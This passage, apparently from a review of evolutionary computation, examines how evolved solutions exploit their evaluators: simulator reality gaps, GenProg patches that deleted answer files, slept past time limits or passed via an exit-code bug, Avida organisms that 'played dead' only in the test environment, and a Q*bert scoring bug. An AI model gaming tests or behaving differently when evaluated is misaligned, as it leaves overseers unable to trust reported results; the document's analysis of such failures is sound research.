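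Selection then favours both a high simulated score and a low predicted discrepancy. One controller beats another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Suppose controller A scores 100 with a predicted discrepancy of 60, B scores 80 with 10, and C scores 70 with 20. B beats C on both measures, but neither A nor B beats the other, so the search keeps A and B. A search that used the score alone would have chosen A, whose high score may come from an error in the simulator.

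Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach in 2013 on a navigation task with the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and on a walking task with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. In both tasks, they needed only about ten experiments on the physical robot to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

Ten experiments cannot cover every kind of behaviour, so the prediction for an unfamiliar gait may be very unreliable. The regression model is also part of the evaluator, so selection will favour controllers whose discrepancy the model underestimates. Running some of the favoured controllers on the robot and refitting the model reduces this problem, but the final controller still needs its own physical trials.

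### Testing in a second simulator

A cheaper check is to run the controller in a different simulator. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used two simulators when evolving whole-body movements for the Nao, a humanoid robot whose many joints make transfer difficult. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles call a second simulator a pseudo-reality if it is used only to evaluate controllers designed in the first.

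Ligot and Birattari investigated whether a controller's performance drops between a simulator and a robot only when the real world is more complex than the simulator. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, they showed that performance can also drop between two simulators. If a controller does worse in a second simulator that is no more complex than the first, it must have adapted to details of the one in which it evolved. Ligot therefore treats the reality gap as a problem of generalisation, like overfitting in machine learning.

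The reality gap affects some controllers more than others. *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) describes rank inversion, in which one controller outperforms another in simulation but does worse in reality. If every controller lost a fifth of its score in reality, the search would still pick the best one, but with rank inversion, further improvement in simulation can make the real robot perform worse.

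A second simulator, called a pseudo-reality, can help to predict such losses. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested several predictors against a large set of earlier observations. Those based on pseudo-reality predicted real performance more accurately than current practice did.

The check fails if both simulators make the same mistake. If both add independent noise to each sensor, a controller that averages its sensors will look steady in both, but Meeden's correlated sensors will still disrupt it on the robot. Simulators by different authors may share a physics library, a table of friction measurements or the assumption that a robot's body never bends. Agreement between two simulators is therefore better evidence when they differ in the parts the controller depends on.

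### What a physical test can miss

Tests on real hardware do not depend on a simulator's assumptions, but they are slow, so researchers can usually run only a few. *RoboBridge* (2026) describes a system that evolves a robot's skills in simulation and continues to revise them on the real robot. The researchers compared success on three physical tasks without the skills, with the skills taken directly from simulation, and after ten episodes of further evolution on the robot, using 15 trials for each task. This comparison tests whether simulated experience helps, but measuring the reality gap would also require the success rate of the same skills on the same tasks in simulation. Even then, 15 trials would give only a rough estimate, because 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent.

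Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, dispensed with simulation altogether. For *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), he evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone, and an instrument called an integrator added up its output voltage during each burst. If i is the integrator's reading for one burst, the score was

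(1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected a measurement error. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit just copied its input to its output. Thompson's constants imply a difference of about 0.7 percent. Without the correction, these useless circuits earned a small score and the search could not improve on them. Thompson chose the constants so that such circuits scored zero.

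After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to do the task perfectly. Thompson found that some cells affected the circuit's performance even though no wire led from them to the output. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a simulation of the chip's logic would have left out.

The circuit worked at every temperature the chip had experienced during evolution, a range of about 10 °C around 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was wrong a small fraction of the time. He also moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score there, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population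 again contained a perfect circuit.

The score was accurate in this case, because the circuit did distinguish the tones, but the tests during evolution covered only one patch of silicon and a narrow range of temperatures. Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, though the 1996 paper does not include that test. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, much as Jakobi varied his simulator between trials. He cautioned that even this could not cover every combination of conditions.

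*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) provides evidence that evolved circuits can depend on the individual chip. The researchers evolved circuits on real chips to switch an output on and off at a chosen frequency, but the resulting frequency changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon used.

These oscillators also met their target by aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slow one because the measurements are too far apart. For example, an instrument that samples a signal 1,000 times a second gets the same readings from a 1,010 Hz oscillation as from a 10 Hz one, because the faster signal completes exactly one extra cycle between samples. An oscilloscope fast enough to show each cycle would expose this, but testing on ten chips would not if the same instrument measured them all.

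## Program repair: when the test suite was the fitness function

When an evolutionary search repairs software, the evaluator can run each modified program directly, without a simulator. It still has to decide whether the program behaved correctly, and for most software the only description of correct behaviour that a computer can check is a set of tests. Each test runs the program on a fixed input and checks something about the result. Programmers write tests to catch their own mistakes, but in 2009 researchers at the universities of Virginia and New Mexico began to use them as a fitness function.

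### How GenProg works

Their system, GenProg, repairs C programs. The user supplies a faulty program, the tests it fails because of the fault, and the tests it already passes, which represent behaviour that the repair should preserve. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes the version they evaluated in 2012, in which each candidate is a patch, meaning a list of edits to the program's statements.

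To mutate a candidate, GenProg picks a statement to change. It gives a statement that only the failing tests run ten times the weight of one that passing tests run too, and it ignores statements that no test runs. It then deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement in front of it, or replaces it with such a copy. The copies always come from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program that gets something wrong in one place often gets it right in another. GenProg also mixes the edits of two parents. A candidate's score is

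(originally passing tests that it passes) + 2 × (originally failing tests that it passes).

To save time, GenProg scores most candidates on a random sample of the originally passing tests and runs the full set only on those with the highest possible score. The search stops when a candidate passes every test.

Suppose a program fails one of its twelve tests. The original passes 11, and a correct patch passes all 12. A patch that removes the faulty feature also passes all 12, as long as no other test uses that feature. A half-finished repair usually scores no higher than the original, because the failing test still fails.

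The 2012 evaluation covered 105 defects in eight open-source programs, with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests between them. Le Goues and colleagues found the defects by searching the programs' version histories for changes that made a failing test pass. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105. All the runs cost $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 for each reported repair.

### Exploits during development

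Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), who created GenProg, called a talk on ten years of program repair *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. They had met this problem with one of the first programs they tried, a small web server called nullhttpd. According to Westley Weimer's lecture slides, *Automated Program Repair*, the server had five tests and a fault that let attackers in through POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

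Three later exploits became well known through the collection by Lehman and colleagues. In the first, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

The tests treated ordered output as proof that the program had sorted its input. A test for order looks for a neighbouring pair in which the first item is larger than the second, so an empty list passes because it has no pairs. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Adding only a length check would reject the empty list but still accept 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2. The database schedule that left out 99 of 100 transactions passed its evaluator because of a similar omission.

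The second exploit appeared when the researchers were repairing assembly code and compiled programs. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found them still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and from then on the evaluator gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

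The test's author had assumed that output must be right if a comparison finds no difference, which is true only if the correct answer is still there to compare with. The evaluation also depended on one candidate's run not affecting another's score. An exploit normally has to spread by reproduction, which takes about a dozen generations in the tournament calculation given earlier. This one raised every score at once because all the candidates shared the same files. After that, selection could no longer favor better candidates over worse ones. An evaluator can prevent this by giving each candidate a fresh copy of the files it needs, keeping the correct answers where no candidate can write, and treating a missing answer as an error.

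The third exploit involved a limit on processor time. Random edits to a program often create endless loops, so the evaluator must be able to stop candidates that will never finish. The researchers expected such programs to keep the processor busy until they reached the limit, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The operating system suspends a sleeping program, which then uses almost no processor time and could run for a week without reaching a ten-second limit. An evaluator can stop these programs by limiting elapsed time instead.

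Lehman and colleagues list all three cases under misspecified fitness functions. That label fits the sorting tests, which correctly measured whether the output was in order. The other two are better classed as evaluation bugs, because nobody meant a missing file to count as a match or a sleeping program to escape the time limit. The collection reports that in all three cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

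Some candidates did damage without any clear benefit to their scores. Weimer's slides mention programs that killed the command shell that had started them, and programs that used so much memory that Linux shut down GenProg itself. Others sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the group was renting, warned the group that it looked like a spammer.

### Errors in the published evaluation

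The researchers caught those exploits because the results were absurd. Errors in the 2012 evaluation were harder to see, because GenProg's patches were small edits to large programs and few people had reason to read them closely. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, audited the patches reported for GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair replaces evolution with random search but uses GenProg's evaluation code. AE, which comes from GenProg's own group, tries possible patches one after another, skips any it can identify as equivalent to an earlier one, and adjusts the order as test results come in.

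Qi and colleagues applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They then checked whether the patches that passed had repaired the defect.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave wrong output on at least one original test | 304 | 76 | 27 |
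| Passed the original tests but were incorrect | 105 | 40 | 24 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a patch that passed | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The analysis covered only the first five RSRepair patches for each defect. Seventy-three percent of GenProg's patches failed tests that GenProg had recorded as passed. GenProg's five correct patches repaired two defects, so the $403 experiment cost about $200 per correctly repaired defect.

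Many of the false passes came from php, an interpreter for a language used on websites. When a program ends on a Unix-like system, the system returns a status number. Part of this number is the exit code, which the program sets itself and which is zero if it reports no error. Another part records whether the system killed the program. GenProg's evaluation code shifted the number right by eight bits, which left only the exit code, and accepted the patch if the result was zero.

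If a program exits with code 1 to report an error, the status is 256. Shifting it eight bits to the right gives 1, and the test correctly fails. If the program crashes because it tries to use memory it is not allowed to access, the status is typically 11. Shifting 11 eight bits to the right gives 0, so the evaluator recorded the crash as a pass. Weimer confirms in his slides that GenProg produced patches for php that always crashed and passed the tests for this reason.

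The php tests had another fault. The script that ran each test and reported the result was written in php, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore make the script report success when a test had failed. Qi and colleagues give the number of reported php patches as 196 in one place and 167 in another, but by either count only 29 passed the tests. Those 29 covered five of the 28 php defects that GenProg was reported to have repaired.

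Weak checks also let through incorrect patches for libtiff, a library for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program returned an exit code of zero, which a patched program could do even if it wrote a wrong image. When Qi and colleagues compared the images and related data with the correct output, 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches failed. Checking only the exit code is useful to a human programmer, who is trying to process the image correctly and mainly wants to know if a change has caused an error, but it is much less useful for judging a search that will accept any edit that makes the program return zero.

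Whether the libtiff failures come from an evaluation bug is debatable. GenProg's evaluator ran the libtiff developers' tests unchanged, and the patches passed. If passing those tests is enough, the 137 libtiff patches count as passes and GenProg's total rises from 110 to 247 out of 414. Qi and colleagues count them as failures because systems of this kind are supposed to accept only patches that give correct output on every test input. The php faults are more clearly evaluation bugs, since no one intended a crash to count as a pass. Five patches are correct whichever way the libtiff patches are counted.

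That number rests on judgements about what each program should do, but Qi and colleagues give evidence for them. For every passing patch they called incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault. The benchmark's reference version of each program passed these new tests. They also found that 36 of the 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes to what a program does. A search of version histories picks up such changes because a new feature can make a failing test pass, just as a repair can.

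Some of the incorrect patches would have caused harm. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for numeric overflow. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches left a program unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing a non-empty file.

### Running GenProg with a repaired evaluation

Qi and colleagues corrected the evaluation code, strengthened the libtiff scripts and added their new tests. They then repeated every GenProg run that had led to an incorrect patch, using the same random seeds. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added a test for each of those defects and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

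They suggest two explanations. GenProg can only delete statements or copy existing ones, so it may be unable to build a correct patch. A later system called SPR, which can make more kinds of edit, has correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects in its search space, and GenProg could build only three of those patches. The fitness function may also give too little guidance. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the search towards a repair. According to Weimer's slides, about 99 percent of candidates had identical test results. Under these conditions an evolutionary search behaves much like a random one, and the RSRepair paper had reported that random search found patches faster.

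### Kali, a system that only removes code

Of GenProg's 110 patches that passed the original tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting code or exiting a function or the program early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Some of the patches looked more complicated, but the extra edits made no difference. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, which only removes functionality. It can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return statement so that the rest of a function never runs.

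Kali ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in a defect and tries its edits on the top 500 in a fixed order. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect it managed to patch, and Kali usually found a passing patch within tens of minutes. The researchers ran it on all 105 defects with the corrected evaluation code and the original test inputs. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three.

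GenProg appeared to repair 18 defects and correctly repaired two, while AE appeared to repair 27 and correctly repaired three. The difference between two and three correct repairs is too small to rank the systems, and RSRepair's results are hard to compare because it attempted only 24 defects. Kali is more useful as a control, because it cannot write new code and so its results show how many defects a system can appear to repair on these tests by removing functionality. GenProg and AE did no better than Kali, so the benchmark gives no evidence that their more elaborate searches achieved more.

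A control of this kind might have exposed the problem in 2012, before anyone had found the faults in the evaluation code. A system that only removes code would probably have "repaired" a large share of the defects under the faulty evaluator, which would have been reason enough to check the tests. Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues rather than as repairs, because the code Kali removes is often the code the developers later changed.

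### Patches that overfit valid tests

Correcting the evaluation code removes 304 of GenProg's 414 patches but leaves 105 incorrect ones that really did pass. These overfit the tests.

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this effect with held-out tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected faulty programs from an introductory programming course in which about 200 students had written six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other from the instructor's solution, mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and picks inputs that together exercise all its branches.

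The researchers gave GenProg the instructor's tests, or a random part of them, and 20 attempts at each repair. It found at least one patch for 466 of 778 faulty programs. They then ran the patched programs on generated tests that GenProg had never used. The median patch passed 75.0 percent of these tests, and the mean was 68.7 percent. RSRepair, which the study calls TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, both systems were more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out tests than to fix it.

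These percentages cannot be compared directly with the counts from Qi and colleagues. A patch that passes three quarters of the held-out tests is still incorrect, and some of those tests may have passed before the repair. The programs were also tiny, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines and only six to ten held-out tests each. Their small size made it possible to give every program two thorough test suites, which large software rarely has.

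Repairs written by people can overfit too. The students knew how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but not what the tests were, and their repairs overfitted. Neither GenProg nor RSRepair did significantly better than the students.

Fuller sets of tests led to better patches in this experiment but to no patches in the re-runs by Qi and colleagues. The two results are compatible because extra tests eliminate wrong patches, and whether any patch remains depends on whether the search can reach a correct one. That is more likely in a 20-line program than in a million-line interpreter.

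### Replies from GenProg's authors and current practice

GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism. Their *Experiments* page now describes the set of 105 defects as deprecated and refers readers to a 2015 replacement with "important corrections". Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues describe this replacement, ManyBugs, in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. It has 185 defects, each validated more strictly. The corrections were incomplete when Qi and colleagues submitted their paper. A crash in php no longer counted as a pass, but the patched interpreter still ran its own tests, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

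The benchmark's creators explain on its web page, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, that they kept the developers' tests because they did not know each project well enough to write down everything its developers had intended. They concede that some of the tests are too weak to support strong claims about correctness and call libtiff's "particularly weak". They thank Qi and colleagues and link to the stricter evaluation code those researchers wrote, but point out that the added checks depend on the researchers' own view of what the programs should do. In 2017, GenProg's creators published a separate note responding to the criticisms.

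Researchers still disagree about how much harm a patch does by deleting functionality. In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues return to an early experiment on a web server with a security hole in a PHP function that replaces text. GenProg's patch closed the hole but stopped the function from replacing single characters. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Le Goues and colleagues argue that such a patch may be acceptable if the hole is dangerous and nobody is available to write a better patch. The replay supports this for that server's visitors, but users of a compression program would soon notice if it could no longer decompress their files.

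According to the retrospective, researchers no longer call a patch correct just because it passes the tests that guided the repair. They usually compare the patch by hand with the developers' own fix, and many add held-out tests, automatically generated tests or fuzzing, which runs the program on large numbers of random or unusual inputs. Tests still guide most repair systems, including recent ones that use language models.

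Le Goues and colleagues think the comparison with the developers' fix is probably too strict, because a defect can have many valid repairs. Their example is openldap, a directory server that attackers could disable through a faulty loop for reading very large request tags. The developers corrected the loop. GenProg removed it, and this limited tags to values up to 127. Since openldap defines only 30 tags, the two versions behave identically in practice, but GenProg's patch would fail a strict comparison.

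## Digital organisms, an Atari game and the 2018 collection of anecdotes

As Feldt had remarked, researchers who caught a search exploiting their evaluator seldom published it. They told the stories in the laboratory or used them as comic relief in conference talks. Lehman and colleagues wanted to record these stories before the people who remembered them retired.

### How the collection was made

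The three organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and picked what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The collection contains 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. It first appeared in 2018, and Lehman and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2020.

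Of the 27 titled entries in the 2018 collection, some of which tell several stories, 11 concern misspecified fitness functions or bugs. The rest describe solutions that were better than expected or results that resembled something in biology.

Those 11 entries also cover subjects other than simulated creatures and program repair. One search produced a lens system that met the formal specification and beat the best published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Another search inferred the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. Its result scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept it.

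In a third case, from a class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. An evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Storing every square of a board a million squares on each side requires room for a trillion squares.

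The range of cases is good evidence that exploits don't depend on one kind of simulator or one careless team, but it doesn't show how often they happen. Nobody knows how many experiments the 90 submissions came from. If there were 900, one in ten produced a story that someone thought worth sending, and if there were 90,000, one in a thousand did. The organisers also chose the stories for their interest, so dull exploits were less likely to be included.

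The collection doesn't provide enough information to estimate how often such bugs occur, even in a single system. It describes one experiment in which organisms got round a test in Avida, a program for evolving digital organisms. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, researchers have used Avida in hundreds of studies. One reported case among hundreds of studies doesn't show that the rate is below one percent, because nobody asked the other teams what they had seen.

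Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises in digital evolution are common. This may well be true, but they base it on practitioners' experience, not a count. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would supply the missing denominator but still leave out any exploit that nobody had noticed.

### Organisms that stopped working when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran the Avida experiment. An Avida organism is a short program that copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* explains that each new copy goes to a random place in a virtual world and replaces whatever was there. There is no separate fitness function, and programs that copy themselves faster become more common. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill 2003)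 describes how Avida also gives extra processor time to programs that perform logical operations on numbers it supplies, so a program that evolves a new operation can copy itself faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. A program can succeed under those conditions by copying itself faster or by becoming harder for mutations to damage, and he wanted to isolate the second effect. He therefore tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

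Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some mutants had code that shut down when it received those numbers. They looked harmless in the test, so the system let them back into the population, where they received other numbers and copied themselves quickly. Ofria told Discover (2005) that the organisms were playing dead. The filter selected for this behavior without the organisms needing any notion of a test, because it deleted fast copiers unless they happened to stop on those numbers.

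Ofria then made the test supply random numbers, drawn the same way as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now performed the rewarded operations at random, only some of the time. If a mutant performs an operation with probability q and the test runs it once, it passes with probability 1 − q. If q is 1/2, the mutant has an even chance of surviving the test, and afterwards it gains from the operation in about half its runs.

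Repeating the test would not have solved the problem completely. A mutant passes k independent tests with probability

(1 − q)^k.

With ten tests, a mutant that performs the operation half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts, while one that performs it 5 percent of the time passes in 60 percent of attempts. The second mutant gains less from the operation, but the gain continues in every later generation, and further mutations can add to it.

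Ofria finally corrected the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and, during the experiment itself, deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped the organisms, because he was now measuring them where they gained their advantage.

He noticed the fault because copying rates rose in an experiment he had designed to prevent that, whereas in an ordinary search the same rise would have looked like success.

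### Networks that ignored the food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses what it learned before. Each network controlled a simulated animal that met nutritious and poisonous items. The network received a reward signal when the animal ate food and a punishment signal when it ate poison. The researchers changed which items were poisonous from one generation to the next, so that networks had to learn this during their lifetimes instead of inheriting it.

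In an early version of the experiment, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including the ones that identified the food. They still seemed to distinguish food from poison. Lehman and colleagues report that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could predict the next item from the last reward.

For example, a network could eat the first item, then skip the next item after a reward and eat the next item after a punishment or a skipped item. It would make no mistakes if the first item was food, and only one, on that first item, if it was poison. Such a network learns nothing about particular foods, so it has nothing to forget, and the experiment would have appeared to show that it had overcome catastrophic forgetting.

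The researchers corrected this by randomising the order. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the published experiment, in which each network saw two nutritious and two poisonous items a day in random order. This leaves a little regularity, because after one nutritious item, two of the three items left that day are poisonous. Working through the six possible orders of food and poison shows that the simple rule now makes the right choice 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for eating everything. Even a perfect player that knew what every past item had been, but could not identify the next one, would be right only 71 percent of the time.

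The published networks did better than that. Ellefsen and colleagues compared networks evolved with and without a penalty for connections. The median share of correct choices was 0.94 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. The typical network in both groups must therefore have used information about the items themselves, and the correction worked as intended.

The 2015 article describes the random order but not the exploit that made it necessary. The omission does not undermine the results, but a researcher who built a similar task from the article would not learn that a fixed order can make the task exploitable.

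### A million points at Q*bert

In the video game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used it and seven other Atari games to test whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with a newer one from OpenAI. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers selected joystick moves based on the screen image. In each generation, the search made 798 altered copies of the network, ran each for one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

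The search found two ways to collect points without working through the levels. In one, the player waits until an enemy is beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the player then repeats the move. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life by jumping, but killing the enemy earns enough points to win an extra one.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write instead that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug. If they are right, the search exploited a programming error, whereas if the first account is right, the game may be working as designed and its score is a misspecified objective for anyone who wants a player that completes levels. The collection also differs from an earlier account on what the fault was in the case of Feldt's aircraft.

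The other exploit was clearly a bug. The player finishes the first level and then jumps about, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the second level, but the cubes start to blink and the score climbs rapidly, reaching nearly a million points by the time limit of 100,000 frames. The previous best had been about 24,000. The points seemed able to continue indefinitely, so doubling the time limit might have doubled the score.

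The trick was also unreliable. The researchers played the best network 30 times from slightly different starts, and 22 games ended with low scores. The average was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Nearly all of that average came from the bug, because the 22 low scores added little and the other eight games averaged at most about 987,000 points. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, both below the previous best.

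Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the discovery of bugs among the paper's contributions, admitted that they did not know why the game behaved as it did, linked to videos and reported the 22 low scores. Their main conclusion does not depend on the exploit. In 24 comparisons across the eight games, the simple method did significantly better than OpenAI's in nine and significantly worse in seven. The million-point games affected only one of these comparisons, and the two methods would look evenly matched without that comparison.

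Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers had not known of the bug. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used a later version of the game. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said in the BBC's "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game" that the behaviour didn't look right, but that he was not familiar with the later version's code.

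### A suspicious result that was correct

Babak Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a system that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, on a standard exercise called the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer has several data inputs and a few address inputs, and it outputs the data input that the address selects. The search produced sets of rules that seemed too small to do this correctly. Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, every answer was right.

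The explanation was the order in which the system applied the rules. Take the smallest multiplexer, with one address input and two data inputs. If each rule has to be correct by itself, four rules are needed:

- if the address is 0 and the first data input is 1, output 1;
- if the address is 0 and the first data input is 0, output 0;
- if the address is 1 and the second data input is 1, output 1;
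- if the address is 1 and the second data input is 0, output 0.

If the system tries rules in order and stops at the first that applies, three rules are enough. The two rules that output 1 come first, followed by a rule that outputs 0 in every other case. With 16 data inputs, the same change reduces 32 rules to 17. Hodjat's evolved rules may have differed from these, but they also saved space by relying on the order.

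The exhaustive test could show that Hodjat's solution was correct because the problem is finite and the right answer for each input is easy to work out independently. A multiplexer with 16 data inputs and four address inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Researchers cannot test every possible game of Q*bert or every possible landing of a simulated aircraft. A researcher who rejected every surprising result as a bug would have discarded Hodjat's solution.

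Other surprises are harder to classify. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too far and lose a few points. One organism scored perfectly because it had evolved a way to count its steps and stop after a fixed number. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, which it is for that trail, but on a task with trails of different lengths the same behaviour would be overfitting.

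### Creativity, debugging and unnoticed faults

Lehman and colleagues regard many of these results as creative, using a common definition from psychology that requires something to be both original and effective. An exploit is often original, but whether it is effective depends on the goal. The empty list that GenProg returned passed the tests but was useless for sorting. Lehman and colleagues partly recognise this difference by putting "legitimate solutions" in a separate category.

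Their practical argument is stronger. Like Feldt, they value exploits for revealing faults in software. Evolution can also expose faults that make a task harder. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor was not working. The arm was turning itself by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back.

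This kind of debugging can be slow. Chris Adami, who led Avida's early development, told O'Neill that his team would leave the system running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction. Getting to know the system well enough took most of the next five years.

It also works only if somebody notices an exploit, and the anecdotes all come from people who did. Other exploits end up in published results, as GenProg's false passes did. The collection cannot show how many such cases there are, because researchers can't report exploits they missed.

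Lehman and colleagues share this concern and advise researchers to watch their evolved solutions regularly and look for ways a search could exploit their design choices. They also warn that papers usually present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and that reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the researchers found and corrected several exploits, found none, or never looked.

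Publishing code lets other people look for bugs in it. Avida's developers made their code freely available, and after they published results in 2003 on the evolution of complex features, creationists downloaded it repeatedly, hoping to find a fatal flaw. Ofria told Discover that by 2005 the creationists had found a few minor glitches but nothing serious.

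## Optimisation benchmarks that favoured new algorithms

The exploits described so far were single candidates, such as a robot body, a patch or a neural network. A flaw in the test problems researchers use to compare search methods can make a whole algorithm look better than it is. Researchers who propose a new metaheuristic, a general-purpose optimisation procedure such as an evolutionary algorithm or a particle swarm, usually run it on a set of standard mathematical functions. They report how close it comes to each function's lowest value within a fixed number of function evaluations, each of which calculates the function at one point.

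Many of the benchmark functions have their lowest value at the centre of the search range, often where every variable is zero. A method that drifts towards the centre for any reason will appear to solve them. The functions return the values their authors intended, so the flaw is a misspecified objective. Some comparisons also miscounted function evaluations, which is an evaluation bug.

### A search that ignores the function

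The simplest standard function is the sum of squares. With 30 variables, each between −100 and 100, it is

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₃₀².

In the sphere benchmark, the function f is the sum of the squares of 30 coordinates, each between −100 and 100. Its lowest value is 0, at the centre of the range. Suppose a method starts at a random point and at each step multiplies its position by a random number between 0 and 1, never using the value of f to decide where to go. At a random starting point f averages 100,000, and each step cuts the expected value to a third, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. After 28 steps the expected value is below 10⁻⁸, which is close enough to zero to count as a solution.

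Moving the best point to −20 in every coordinate changes each term to (x + 20)². The method still moves towards zero, where f is 30 × 20², or 12,000, and stays there however long it runs. The shift does not make the problem harder for a method that really searches.

Published methods do use the function's value, but some include a step like this one. Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, give a condition for spotting it. An update that builds a new point as a weighted sum of existing points works the same way wherever the function lies only if the weights add up to 1. Differential evolution, a widely used method from the 1990s, builds a new point as a + F(b − c), and its weights 1, F and −F add up to 1. In the example above, the only weight is the random number, which is less than 1.

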